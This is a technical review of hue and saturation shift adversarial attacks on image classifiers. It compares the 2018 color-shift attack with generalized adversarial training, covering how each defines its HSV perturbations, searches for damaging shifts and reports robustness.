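# Hue and saturation shift attacks on image classifiers, and training against them

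## Background: adversarial examples and color

A hue and saturation shift attack recolors a picture so that an image classifier mislabels it. The attacker shifts every hue by the same angle around the color wheel, raises or lowers the saturation of the whole picture, and changes nothing else. If a red car becomes green, a person still recognizes it as a car, but a classifier that labeled the red car correctly may label the green one a frog. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2018 and developed training methods to make classifiers withstand them.

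An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Each pixel of the picture is given as three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). Each number runs from 0 to 1 or, in most image files, from 0 to 255. Most experiments on color attacks use one of two collections of labeled pictures, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

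### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it but a person would still give it the original label. The alteration must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could get a picture of a cat classified as a truck by replacing it with a picture of a truck. Researchers define this limit with a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of an image that the attacker may choose from.

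The most common limit on adversarial changes to an image is an L-infinity bound, which restricts how far any single pixel component may move. A typical bound is 8/255, which lets a red component of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale end up anywhere between 92 and 108. All 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 image may move that far at once, and to a person the result still looks like the original, perhaps with faint noise.

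To find a damaging image inside the set, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original image or a random point near it and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel component. The attack moves every component a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction, so it increases the loss even though its name includes "descent". The operation $\Pi$ then moves any component that has left the perturbation set back to the set's edge.

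Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Adversarial training chooses the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average, over images $x$ with correct labels $y$, of the largest loss that any allowed change $\delta$ can cause. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, each training step replaces the images with the worst versions PGD finds, then updates the parameters as usual.

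Adversarial training works only if the inner search comes close to the true worst case. The loss has many local peaks, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though isolated higher peaks might exist. Their trained network kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an iterative attack with full access to the network.

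A low value of the min-max objective guarantees low loss only for changes in the set $S$. A network could have almost no loss anywhere within 8/255 of its training images and still fail on an image turned upside down. Mądry and colleagues presented the L-infinity bound as one choice of $S$ and left more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity to future research. The formula does not require the changes to be small or noise-like. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) keep the formula but define $S$ as combinations of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast changes, rotations and L-infinity noise. They call this method generalized adversarial training (GAT).

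### Two ways of keeping score

Papers on attacks tend to report attack success rate, while papers on defenses tend to report robust accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. Model A classifies 900 correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 630 of those, so its robust accuracy is 27% (270/1,000) and the attack success rate is 70% (630/900). Model B classifies 800 correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 540 of those, so its robust accuracy is 26% (260/1,000) and the attack success rate is 67.5% (540/800). The attack succeeds more often against Model A, which has higher robust accuracy only because it classified more images correctly before the attack.

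| | Correct before attack | Flipped by attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 630 | 27% | 70% |
| Model B | 800 | 540 | 26% | 67.5% |

If images misclassified before an attack also count as wrong under attack, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. Hsiung and colleagues report both robust accuracy and attack success rate, and measure the success rate over the images each model initially classified correctly. When a paper gives only one of the two, the clean accuracy is useful for comparing it with other results.

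### Hue, saturation and value

Defining a color attack requires a description of color that makes recoloring an image easy to express. RGB is awkward for this because turning orange into green means changing all three components by different amounts. HSV describes the same color by its hue (position on the color wheel), saturation (colorfulness) and value (the largest of the three RGB components).

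Smith (1978) published the conversion in *Color Gamut Transform Pairs* after it had been used in painting programs for several years. He suggests picturing a color as three bars whose heights are the amounts of red, green and blue. Value is the height of the tallest bar. The height of the shortest bar is the amount of gray mixed into the color. Removing that gray leaves a mixture of at most two primaries, which determines the hue.

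With components between 0 and 1, and $m$ for the smallest of the three, the formulas in OpenCV's *Color conversions*, the documentation of a widely used image-processing library, come to this:

$$V = \max(R,G,B), \qquad S = \frac{V-m}{V} \quad (S = 0 \text{ if } V = 0)$$

$$H = \begin{cases} 60\,(G-B)/(V-m) & \text{if } V=R \\ 120 + 60\,(B-R)/(V-m) & \text{if } V=G \\ 240 + 60\,(R-G)/(V-m) & \text{if } V=B \end{cases}$$

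If $H$ comes out negative, add 360.

The pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) is a brownish orange. Its largest component is red, so its value is 0.8. Its smallest component is 0.2, so its saturation is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. Its hue is 60 × (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6 = 20 degrees, slightly toward yellow from red. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees while keeping saturation and value fixed gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), a green. This changes the red component by 0.6, about nineteen times the usual bound of 8/255.

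Papers use different units for hue, which matters when reproducing an attack. OpenCV's formulas give hue in degrees, Hsiung and colleagues use radians from 0 to 2π, and the 2018 paper that started this line of work uses a scale from 0 to 1. The example pixel's hue is 20 in degrees, 0.35 in radians and 0.056 on the 0-to-1 scale.

A gray pixel has equal red, green and blue values, so its saturation is zero. Its hue is undefined because the hue formula divides by zero. Shifting the hue of a gray pixel doesn't change its color, so a pure hue attack has no effect on a black-and-white photograph.

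Value also differs from brightness, although many papers use the words interchangeably. Smith points out that pure red, yellow and white all have the same value, but red has a third of the brightness of white if brightness is the average of the components. OpenCV's grayscale conversion, which weights green most and blue least, gives pure yellow a brightness of 0.89 and pure blue 0.11. A half turn of the color wheel swaps those two colors, so in a grayscale copy, a yellow shape on a blue background changes from light on dark to dark on light, even though the value of every pixel stays the same. HSV is convenient and quick to compute, but an attack that holds value fixed can still change the pattern of light and dark that a person or a network could use to find an object's outline.

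### Changes that are large but keep the object

Small pixel bounds are attractive because anyone can check them. If no component has moved by more than 8/255, researchers can fairly safely assume, without asking a person, that the correct label has not changed. It is much harder to defend the assumption that real attackers would stay within such a bound. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no concrete security scenario that required the usual small-perturbation rules. It urged researchers either to allow the wider range of inputs that a realistic attacker could supply or to give some other reason for studying small perturbations. It also credited the bounds with making follow-up research easy, since everyone could use the same measurable rules.

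Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, had a more technical complaint as well. A small adversarial perturbation is an artificial pattern laid over a natural image, and defenses exploit this, by filtering the noise out or by training the network to disregard it. An image that is smooth and natural-looking, but different, offers such defenses nothing to remove. They therefore dropped the requirement of smallness altogether. Writing $\Omega$ for human vision and $F$ for the classifier, they define a semantic adversarial example of an image $x$ as any image $x^*$ for which

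$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x^*) \neq F(x).$$

The person's label stays the same and the model's label changes. No distance between the two images appears anywhere.

Researchers have since applied the word "semantic" to other attacks. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use it for an attacker who can alter only specific attributes of the image's subject, with a generative model. These attacks all allow plainly visible changes as long as the picture still looks natural.

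Nobody can compute $\Omega$ in the 2018 definition, so an attacker who wants a program to search for $x^*$ has to pick a family of changes and argue in advance that none of them will change the label people give an image. Hosseini and Poovendran picked the global HSV shift, which applies one hue change and one saturation change to every pixel and keeps value fixed. Their color-shift attack, a random search over such shifts, reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to below 10%. Later attacks such as ColorFool recolor different regions of an image differently.

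They argued from the human shape bias that shifting an image's colors does not change its correct label. People learning a new word for an object tend to extend it to things of similar shape, rather than similar color, texture or size. If shape determines whether something is a truck, then a truck in the wrong color is still a truck, and a good classifier should label it as one. They added that networks trained on ImageNet also show a shape bias, citing *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

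The evidence that ImageNet networks favor shape over color is weaker than it sounds. Ritter and colleagues used features from an ImageNet network to compare a probe object with two others, one matching it in shape and one in color. The probe was closer to the shape match 68% of the time on photographs from a psychology laboratory, and 97% of the time on objects against plain white backgrounds that they collected from the web. On the laboratory photographs, it was therefore closer to the color match about a third of the time. The size of the bias also varied widely between networks that differed only in their random initialization. The test measures which cue has more influence when shape and color conflict, so a classifier with a strong shape bias could still use color whenever it helps.

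A more direct test is to remove the color from images and measure how much accuracy drops. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) showed twenty people images of everyday objects in 16 categories for a fifth of a second each, and tested a range of networks on the same images. In grayscale, people kept 99.9% of their original accuracy. ResNet50, an older network design with basic training, kept 92.4%; ConvNeXtV2, a newer design, kept 96.9%; and the small MobileNetV3 kept 85.9%. People hardly need color for this task, while networks need it somewhat more, and color attacks exploit this difference. A ResNet50 had classified most of the images with high confidence, so the gap might well be larger on harder images.

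Grayscale is also an easier test than a hue shift, since making a fire truck gray only removes a clue, whereas making it green adds a misleading one. A network that loses little accuracy on grayscale images could still lose a lot on hue-shifted ones. People, too, might hesitate more over a blue lemon than a gray one.

The shape argument also does not apply to every kind of image. Burgert and colleagues ran the grayscale test on networks trained on medical images and found a substantial drop in accuracy on most of the color datasets, which they attributed to the diagnostic role of color. In a photograph of a skin lesion, a different hue may mean a different diagnosis. The original label may therefore be wrong for a recolored image, in which case a model that changes its prediction has not made a mistake. Training a network to ignore hue in such images teaches it to ignore diagnostic evidence.

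When recoloring an image leaves its correct label unchanged, training on recolored images is the natural defense. Hosseini and Poovendran tried a simple version, training a network on random color shifts without searching for the worst ones. The network withstood the color-shift attack far better than before. They cautioned that robustness gained this way need not mean that a network has learned higher-level features of the objects, and that theirs was probably still vulnerable to other semantic attacks.

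Training on worst-case HSV shifts might only make the network's output insensitive to the two numbers that the attacker controls, a hue angle and a saturation change, and leave the network as fragile as before in other ways. Or, by making color unreliable, it might push the network toward shape and other cues that people use, which could help against changes absent from training, such as region-by-region recoloring, a shift in brightness or L-infinity noise. The min-max formula gives reason to expect only robustness to the shifts used in training. Experiments are needed to determine whether such training also gives broader robustness, meaning higher robust accuracy against perturbations left out of training.

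## Choosing which color shifts to allow

A color attack or defense first requires defining the perturbation set. The literature has at least two definitions of "hue and saturation shift." Both allow any hue angle, but they treat saturation differently, and only one allows an attacker to tint a gray wall green or erase red letters from a white page.

### Adding to saturation or multiplying it

Hosseini and Poovendran add one constant to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation. With both channels on a scale from 0 to 1, their shift is

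$$H^* = (H+\delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S^* = \mathrm{clip}(S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1), \qquad V^* = V.$$

The operation "mod 1" drops whole turns of the color wheel, so a hue of 0.9 shifted by 0.3 becomes 0.2. Clipping replaces any saturation below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1.

In GAT, Hsiung and colleagues also add a constant to the hue, anywhere from −π to π radians, which covers the whole circle. But they multiply the saturation by a factor $k$:

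$$S^* = \mathrm{clip}(k \cdot S,\,0,\,1), \qquad 0.7 \le k \le 1.3.$$

Four pixels illustrate how much the two rules differ. The additive shift here is 0.3 in either direction, to match the 30% that GAT allows.

| Pixel | Saturation before | Subtract 0.3 | Add 0.3 | Multiply by 0.7 | Multiply by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pale | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
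| Brownish orange | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.975 |
| Vivid | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |

Multiplying a pale pixel's saturation changes it very little, while adding a positive or negative amount can quadruple the saturation or remove the color altogether. The two rules give the most similar results on strongly colored pixels.

The budgets differ even more than the formulas. Hosseini and Poovendran set no limit on $\delta_S$. They look for the smallest saturation shift that works, because very large ones make a picture look gray or garish, but their search gradually widens the permitted range to almost ±1. The attack therefore counts as successful whether an image needs a shift of 0.01 or 0.9. GAT restricts shifts to fixed intervals and treats all shifts within them as equally acceptable. The bounds 0.7 and 1.3 don't follow from the mathematics, and a wider interval would probably allow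 more successful attacks. Hsiung and colleagues use the same hue and saturation intervals for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although they reduce the L-infinity bound from 8/255 to 4/255 for ImageNet.

Published results for undefended networks differ widely. The 2018 attack cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. In the supplementary material to the GAT paper, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on the same dataset with one type of shift at a time. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 81.8% under hue shifts and to 94.0% under saturation shifts.

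The saturation range surely explains some of the gap, but the networks and search methods also differ. The 2018 attack shifts hue and saturation together and makes up to 1,000 random attempts per image, whereas GAT takes ten gradient steps. The first of those random attempts changes only the hue, and it fooled the VGG16 on more than 14% of images. GAT's ten-step hue search fooled the ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the images it had classified correctly. One random hue shift was therefore about as effective against the VGG16 as a ten-step search was against the ResNet-50, so the results are inconsistent even without changes in saturation. Separating the causes would require running both perturbation sets on one network with the same search.

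The same budget can also affect accuracy more on one dataset than on another. Hue shifts lowered a WideResNet-34's accuracy from 94.0% to 75.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 95.4% to 93.3% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Digits have no typical color, so color does little to help a network classify them.

### Wrapping hue around the circle

Hue is an angle, so a shift that passes 360 degrees should continue from 0. The formula for the hue attack in the GAT paper instead clips the shifted hue to the interval from 0 to 2π (360 degrees). Taken literally, this gives wrong colors. Pure blue has a hue of 240 degrees, and half a turn brings it to 420, which should wrap around to 60, or yellow. Clipping reduces it to 360, which is red. The same shift would turn every hue from 180 degrees (cyan) to 360 degrees red, so a blue object on a magenta background could lose its outline. Clipping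 would also make half a turn forward differ from half a turn back, although the two are the same on a circle.

The code released with the final paper, *Composite-Adv* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues), almost certainly wraps the hue. It depends on version 0.6.3 of Kornia, an open-source library of image operations through which gradients can pass, and Kornia's hue function adds the shift and keeps the remainder after division by 2π. *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the method, has the same ranges as the final paper but takes the hue modulo 2π.

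That remainder can be negative. A pixel with a hue of 20 degrees shifted by −90 ends up at −70, which is outside the usual range. Kornia's conversion back to RGB treats −70 as 290, so the final color is right.

A dependency on a library does not prove that the attack calls this particular function. Anyone rerunning GAT can check whether the code wraps or clips hue values by shifting the hue of a pure blue pixel by π. The pixel turns yellow if the code wraps and red if it clips.

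### Constant value is not constant brightness

A 120-degree hue shift moves each pixel's red value to green, its green value to blue, and its blue value to red, so the brownish orange (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) becomes the green (0.2, 0.8, 0.4). Shifting a whole image by 120 degrees therefore only permutes its color channels, as does shifting it by 240 degrees. Most other angles produce new values. For example, a 180-degree shift turns the same orange into (0.2, 0.6, 0.8).

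For the orange pixel, a hue shift of just over 3 degrees reaches the usual L-infinity bound of 8/255, as does a saturation factor about 5% away from 1. Nearly all the global HSV shifts that GAT allows are therefore outside the set that ordinary adversarial training covers, at least for images with some strong color.

Luma, a weighted sum of the three components, gives an estimate of how much the pixel's brightness changes while its value stays at 0.8. With the weights in Rec. 709, the standard for high-definition television, it is

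$$Y = 0.2126\,R + 0.7152\,G + 0.0722\,B.$$

The orange pixel has a luma of 0.47, the green one 0.64, and the violet-blue produced by a 240-degree shift only 0.29. A hue shift doesn't change gray, so an orange shape on a gray background with a luma of 0.55 goes from darker than its surroundings to lighter when it is shifted to green. The older weights that OpenCV uses for its grayscale conversion make the rise from orange to green smaller, from 0.50 to about 0.58.

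Saturation changes also affect brightness. Removing all saturation while holding value fixed turns the orange pixel into (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), which is far lighter than it was. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), becomes white, (1, 1, 1), so red letters on a white page would vanish. Hosseini and Poovendran justify HSV by saying that it separates color from the object's structure, which they identify with brightness, but that separation fails at this end of their saturation range. GAT's saturation factor never goes below 0.7, so a red letter would turn somewhat pink but remain legible.

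Image libraries apply saturation factors in different ways, so "saturation 0.7" is ambiguous unless a paper also specifies the method. Kornia's documentation page, *Adjustment*, describes one function that scales the saturation in HSV and another that blends the image with its grayscale copy, as the Python imaging library PIL does. With a factor of 0.7, the first turns the orange pixel into (0.80, 0.52, 0.38). The second gives roughly (0.71, 0.43, 0.29), which keeps the luma but lowers the value.

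### Gray pixels

Changing the hue of a gray pixel such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has no effect, and neither does multiplying its saturation, which is zero. Under GAT's definition, a black-and-white photograph therefore has no altered versions, and the attack doesn't change a network's accuracy on such photographs. A dataset with many nearly colorless pictures will make every network look robust.

A gray pixel has no hue, so when a saturation shift gives it a color, that color depends on the software's convention rather than on the scene. Most software assigns gray the hue 0, which is red. A saturation shift of 0.3 then turns the gray pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into the dull red (0.5, 0.35, 0.35), and adding a hue shift of 120 degrees makes it the dull green (0.35, 0.5, 0.35). In Kornia's conversion code, the hue of a gray pixel depends on which of the three equal channels the code treats as the largest,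 so it could be red, green or blue.

Nearly gray pixels cause more trouble when a constant is added to saturation. The pixels (0.50, 0.49, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.49, 0.50) look the same to a person, but the first has a red hue and the second has a blue hue. Adding 0.3 to the saturation of both makes them clearly reddish and bluish. A gray road with slight camera noise can therefore come out speckled, which a single global shift was supposed to prevent. Multiplying the saturation by 1.3 instead leaves both pixels looking gray.

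In *CARBEN*, a benchmark built on GAT's attacks, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) give one physical reason for allowing hue and saturation shifts, which is that a camera lens might have a filter or mask over it. Unlike either HSV shift, though, a real filter absorbs some wavelengths more than others, so it darkens the picture and tints even the gray parts. If RGB values are proportional to the amount of light, a filter that halves red turns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.25, 0.5, 0.5), and GAT's set contains no such change. A hue shift can turn a purely red car green, which a filter can't do because no green light from the car reaches the lens. Global HSV shifts are closer to repainting every colored surface in the scene, so robustness to them is at best indirect evidence of robustness to filters.

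### What clipping destroys

A hue shift that wraps around the color wheel can be undone, apart from rounding, by shifting back by the same angle. Multiplying saturation by a factor can also be undone, as long as no pixel's saturation is clipped at 1. A factor of 1.3 pushes every saturation above about 0.77 past 1, and clipping then sets them all to exactly 1. For example, the reds (0.8, 0.16, 0.16) and (0.8, 0.04, 0.04) have saturations of 0.8 and 0.95, and both become (0.8, 0, 0). An edge between regions of these two colors would disappear, and dividing the saturation by 1.3 would not restore it.

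The additive form clips at both ends, and clipping at the lower end does more damage. If the shift subtracts 0.3, every pixel with a saturation of 0.3 or less becomes gray, and gray has no hue. A pale pink and a pale blue of equal value become the same gray, and no later shift can restore the difference between them.

The argument that a color shift keeps the correct label because it keeps the shape is sound for hue rotation as far as color edges are concerned, since rotation never makes two different colors equal. The argument is weaker for saturation changes that clip many pixels, because clipping can make different colors equal. It would help to record what share of pixels clipping changed in each successful adversarial image, and to look at the images where that share is high.

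### Two numbers per image

If an attacker only had to keep each pixel's value fixed, they could choose a separate hue and saturation for every pixel, which makes 2,048 free numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. Hosseini and Poovendran rejected this because the results contain visible noise. Using the same shift for every pixel keeps the picture smooth and reduces the choice to two numbers.

The allowed color shifts can produce images very far from the original, but there are few of them. With hue in whole degrees and GAT's saturation factor in steps of 0.01, an image has 360 × 61 = 21,960 altered versions, which a computer can try one by one. The L-infinity bound of 8/255 lets each component take up to 17 values. For the 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 image, that makes about $10^{3780}$ combinations, all close to the original.

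Because the set is so small, an attacker has limited control over the outcome. Hosseini and Poovendran also tried to push the VGG16 toward particular wrong labels, and succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on correctly classified images, or about three of the nine wrong labels per image on average.

A small set is also easier to defend, and an attacker who recolors only the sky has already left it.

### HSV or Lab

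An advantage of HSV is that every combination of hue, saturation and value is a color a screen can show, but equal steps in HSV do not look equal. The Lab color space was designed to fix this. It describes a color by its lightness L and two coordinates, a (from green to red) and b (from blue to yellow), chosen so that the straight-line distance between two colors roughly matches how different they look.

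The same 60-degree hue shift can produce color changes of very different sizes in Lab. It moves pure blue to magenta, a distance of about 58, and pure cyan to blue, a distance of about 169. In the second case, lightness alone falls from 91 to 32. Lab works best for small differences, so these distances are only a rough guide, but they show that a hue budget in degrees allows a much bigger visible change in some pictures than in others. It allows almost none in a very dark picture, since a pixel with a value of 0.05 cannot change by more than 0.05 in any component.

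An attacker working in Lab could hold lightness fixed instead of value and limit the distance each color moves. This would prevent the change from dark-on-light to light-on-dark, and the limit would allow about the same perceived change for every color. But many combinations of L, a and b are colors a screen can't show. For example, turning pure blue toward yellow at the same lightness and strength leads to a dark yellow more vivid than any in RGB. The program has to clip it, with the same loss of information as before. Tsai and colleagues mention a 2019 attack by Laidlaw and Feizi that works in LUV, another space built around perceived differences.

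For global shifts, HSV is a reasonable space for testing whether a network depends on particular colors, but a poor one for limiting how different the picture may look, because degrees of hue and units of saturation don't measure visible difference.

### What to report

Two robust accuracies under "hue and saturation attack" are comparable only if the papers give enough detail to show that the attackers had the same options. That requires at least the following:

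- The color space and the formula for each shift, including whether saturation is added to, multiplied or blended with gray, and which quantity stays fixed.
- The range of each shift, with units. PyTorch's *adjust_hue* takes a number from −0.5 to 0.5 in turns of the wheel, whereas Kornia's function takes radians. A setting of 0.5 is half a turn in the first and about 29 degrees in the second.
- Whether hue wraps, where saturation clips, and what hue the software gives a gray pixel.
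- Whether the program rounds the altered image to whole numbers from 0 to 255 before classifying it. An attack that works only on unrounded numbers would fail once someone saved the picture as an ordinary file.
- Whether hue and saturation vary together or one at a time, and the order of any other changes. On an ImageNet network trained against L-infinity noise, Hsiung and colleagues succeeded on 72.3% of images with a hue shift followed by such noise, and on 64.6% with the noise first.
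- The ranges used in training as well as in testing. If they are the same, the result cannot show whether robustness extends even to slightly larger shifts.
- The search method and the number of attempts per image.
- The network, the dataset and the clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy affects how results compare even when the experiments seem otherwise identical. A programmer independently reimplemented GAT's single attacks in a repository named after the 2018 paper by Hosseini and Poovendran. In that test, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 had 81.65% accuracy under hue shifts, almost exactly the 81.8% in the GAT paper. But its clean accuracy was 92.72% instead of 95.2%, so the attack caused it to misclassify about 12% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with about 14% in the original. The repository also shows five images that the network misclassified because of saturation shifts, two of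 them with a factor of exactly 0.700, the lowest that the budget allows.

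## Finding the worst shift, or proving that none exists

Measured robust accuracy depends on the perturbation set and on how thoroughly an attacker searches it. If a search finds no shift that fools the network, one may still exist. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a proof that covers every allowed shift.

### Random search

Hosseini and Poovendran look for a damaging shift by trial and error. Their program converts an image to HSV and then makes up to 1,000 trials, numbered from 0. Trial $i$ has four steps:

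1. Draw a hue shift at random from the whole color wheel, with every angle equally likely.
2. Draw a saturation shift at random between $-i/1000$ and $i/1000$.
3. Apply both shifts to every pixel, convert the image back to RGB and classify it.
4. Stop if the label differs from the one the network gave the original image.

The program uses only the label that the network returns, not its gradients, so it also works against a classifier that the attacker can reach only over the internet.

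The first trial changes the hue alone. By trial 100 the saturation may move by up to 0.1 in either direction, and by the last trial by almost 1. This widening range favors small saturation shifts. In a full run of 1,000 trials, about 200 change the saturation by less than 0.05 and about 150 change it by more than 0.5. But the program doesn't find the smallest shift that works, because it stops at its first success, and trial 500 is as likely to draw a shift of 0.49 as one of 0.02.

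The search cut the VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, so it fooled the network on about 94% of the images the network had classified correctly. The first trial draws every hue with equal probability, so its success rate of just over 14% is also the average share of the color wheel that fools the VGG16. That share surely varies a lot between images, and some images may have no hue that fools the network.

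Anyone reusing the program should change step 4, which compares the new label with the network's original prediction instead of the correct label. The VGG16 misclassified 6.4% of the test images before any attack. On such an image, a shift may change the wrong label to the right one, and the program would stop and return the result as an adversarial example. It is safer to count those images as errors from the start and to stop only at a wrong label.

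### Gradient steps around the color wheel

Hsiung and colleagues use gradients instead. A hue shift is a single number $\delta$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ gives the direction around the wheel in which the loss rises. Their component-wise PGD starts from a random $\delta$ in the allowed interval $[a,b]$ and repeats the following step $T$ times:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[a,b]}\big(\delta^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big), \qquad \eta = \frac{2.5\,(b-a)}{2T}$$

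As in ordinary PGD, each step uses only the sign of the gradient. The step size $\eta$ is 1.25 times the width of the interval divided by $T$, so $T$ steps are more than enough to cross it. With ten steps, an L-infinity bound of 8/255 gives steps of 2/255, which are tiny changes to each component. The interval for hue is the full circle, so the steps are 45 degrees.

GAT trains with seven steps, which makes each step 64 degrees. For testing, Hsiung and colleagues use ten steps and keep the step size "the same as the training settings." This could mean that they use the same rule to calculate the step size, which would give 45 degrees, or that they keep it at 64 degrees.

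With such long steps, the search tests very few hues. Suppose it starts at a shift of 10 degrees and the loss peaks at 80. The search moves to 55 and then to 100, where the gradient points back toward the peak. It then alternates between 55 and 100 until its ten steps run out, having tested only three hues and missed the worst one.

Hue is circular, so clipping the shift $\delta$ to the interval from −180 to 180 degrees can trap the search at an endpoint. If the search is at 170 degrees and the loss rises with the angle, the next step takes it to 180, and clipping keeps it there. A shift of 190 degrees might fool the classifier, and the attacker may use it because it is the same as a shift of −170, but the search can't cross 180 to reach it. Wrapping $\delta$ around the circle instead of clipping it would fix this.

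The gradient at one hue is also weak evidence about the loss 45 degrees away, because each of a pixel's RGB components is a piecewise linear function of hue. The slope of each component changes at hues 60 or 120 degrees apart, and the pixels of a photograph reach those hues at different shifts.

One of GAT's settings partly makes up for the long steps by stopping the attack during testing as soon as any step fools the network. Hsiung and colleagues found that attack success fell by about 2% without this setting, so their attacks sometimes reach a fooling image and then move away from it.

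For saturation factors between 0.7 and 1.3, each of the ten steps has a length of 0.075. When an attack combines hue and saturation, the method searches for one shift, applies it, and then searches for the other on the altered image, in either order. It can miss a pair of shifts that fools the network only in combination.

### Why one attack leaves 5.7% and the other 81.8%

GAT's hue attack left a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with 81.8% accuracy, while the 2018 search left the VGG16 with 5.7%. If the gap comes mostly from the difference between the searches, the ResNet-50 is much more fragile than its 81.8% accuracy suggests.

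Suppose that a share $p$ of all hues fools the network on a particular image. Then $n$ random trials find at least one of those hues with probability $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Share of hues that fool the network | 1 trial | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

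Ten random trials will usually miss an arc that covers 1% of the hue wheel, or 3.6 degrees, but 1,000 will almost always hit it. Gradient steps can do better than random trials if the loss rises steadily toward the arc, but steps of 45 degrees can jump over it. GAT's search can reach only eight hues from any starting point, unless it runs into an end of the interval. Even if it tested all eight, it would have only an 8% chance of hitting the 3.6-degree arc. So an image with a narrow fooling arc will probably count as robust under GAT's attack and as fooled under the 2018 one.

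The ResNet-50 is probably also more robust than the VGG16. GAT's full search fooled it only about as often as a single random hue fooled the VGG16. Since that search starts at a random hue and then tests others, a single random hue should fool the ResNet-50 less often than it fools the VGG16. But the choice of network is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because a similar gap separates two networks trained against L-infinity noise, one with 8.4% accuracy under the random search and the other with 70.8% under GAT's hue attack.

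The 2018 search's wider saturation range also contributes. On ImageNet, adding saturation shifts to the hue attack lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 50.9% to 45.8%, even within GAT's narrow saturation range.

Repeated runs give mixed evidence about how reliably GAT's search finds the worst hue. Hsiung and colleagues report that the ResNet-50's accuracy under the hue attack was 81.8%, with a spread of 0.0 percentage points across runs. If chance decided the outcome for even 400 of the 10,000 test images, accuracy would typically vary by about 0.1 points. So either the search succeeds on nearly the same images every time, or the runs shared their random starting points. For a GAT-trained network on ImageNet, however, accuracy under the same attack was 51.0% with a spread of 2.5 points, and the results would not vary that much if the search reliably found the worst hue.

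The search and the saturation range probably account for most of the gap, but no published experiment separates their effects. Such an experiment would be easy to run, because Hsiung and colleagues released the trained ResNet-50 with their code. Testing it on 1,000 random hue shifts per image would show how much of the 81.8% remains. The result would also matter for GAT as a defense, since its training images come from the same kind of search with even fewer steps.

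### Grid search

An attacker with only one or two numbers to choose can test evenly spaced values. Testing a hue shift every 5 degrees takes 72 trials and will find any range of shifts wider than 5 degrees that fools the classifier. The same number of random trials would find a 5-degree range only about 63% of the time. Combining the 72 hue shifts with seven saturation factors gives 504 versions of each image, about half as many as the 2018 search allowed. Testing every version of all of CIFAR-10's test images takes about five million classifications, as many as in 100 passes through the training set, without computing any gradients.

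Hsiung and colleagues found that their attack succeeded more often than a grid search and needed much less computation. The comparison covered hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast. A grid with ten values for each of these five parameters has 100,000 points. Their attack needed 250 gradient steps, ten for each parameter from each of five starting points.

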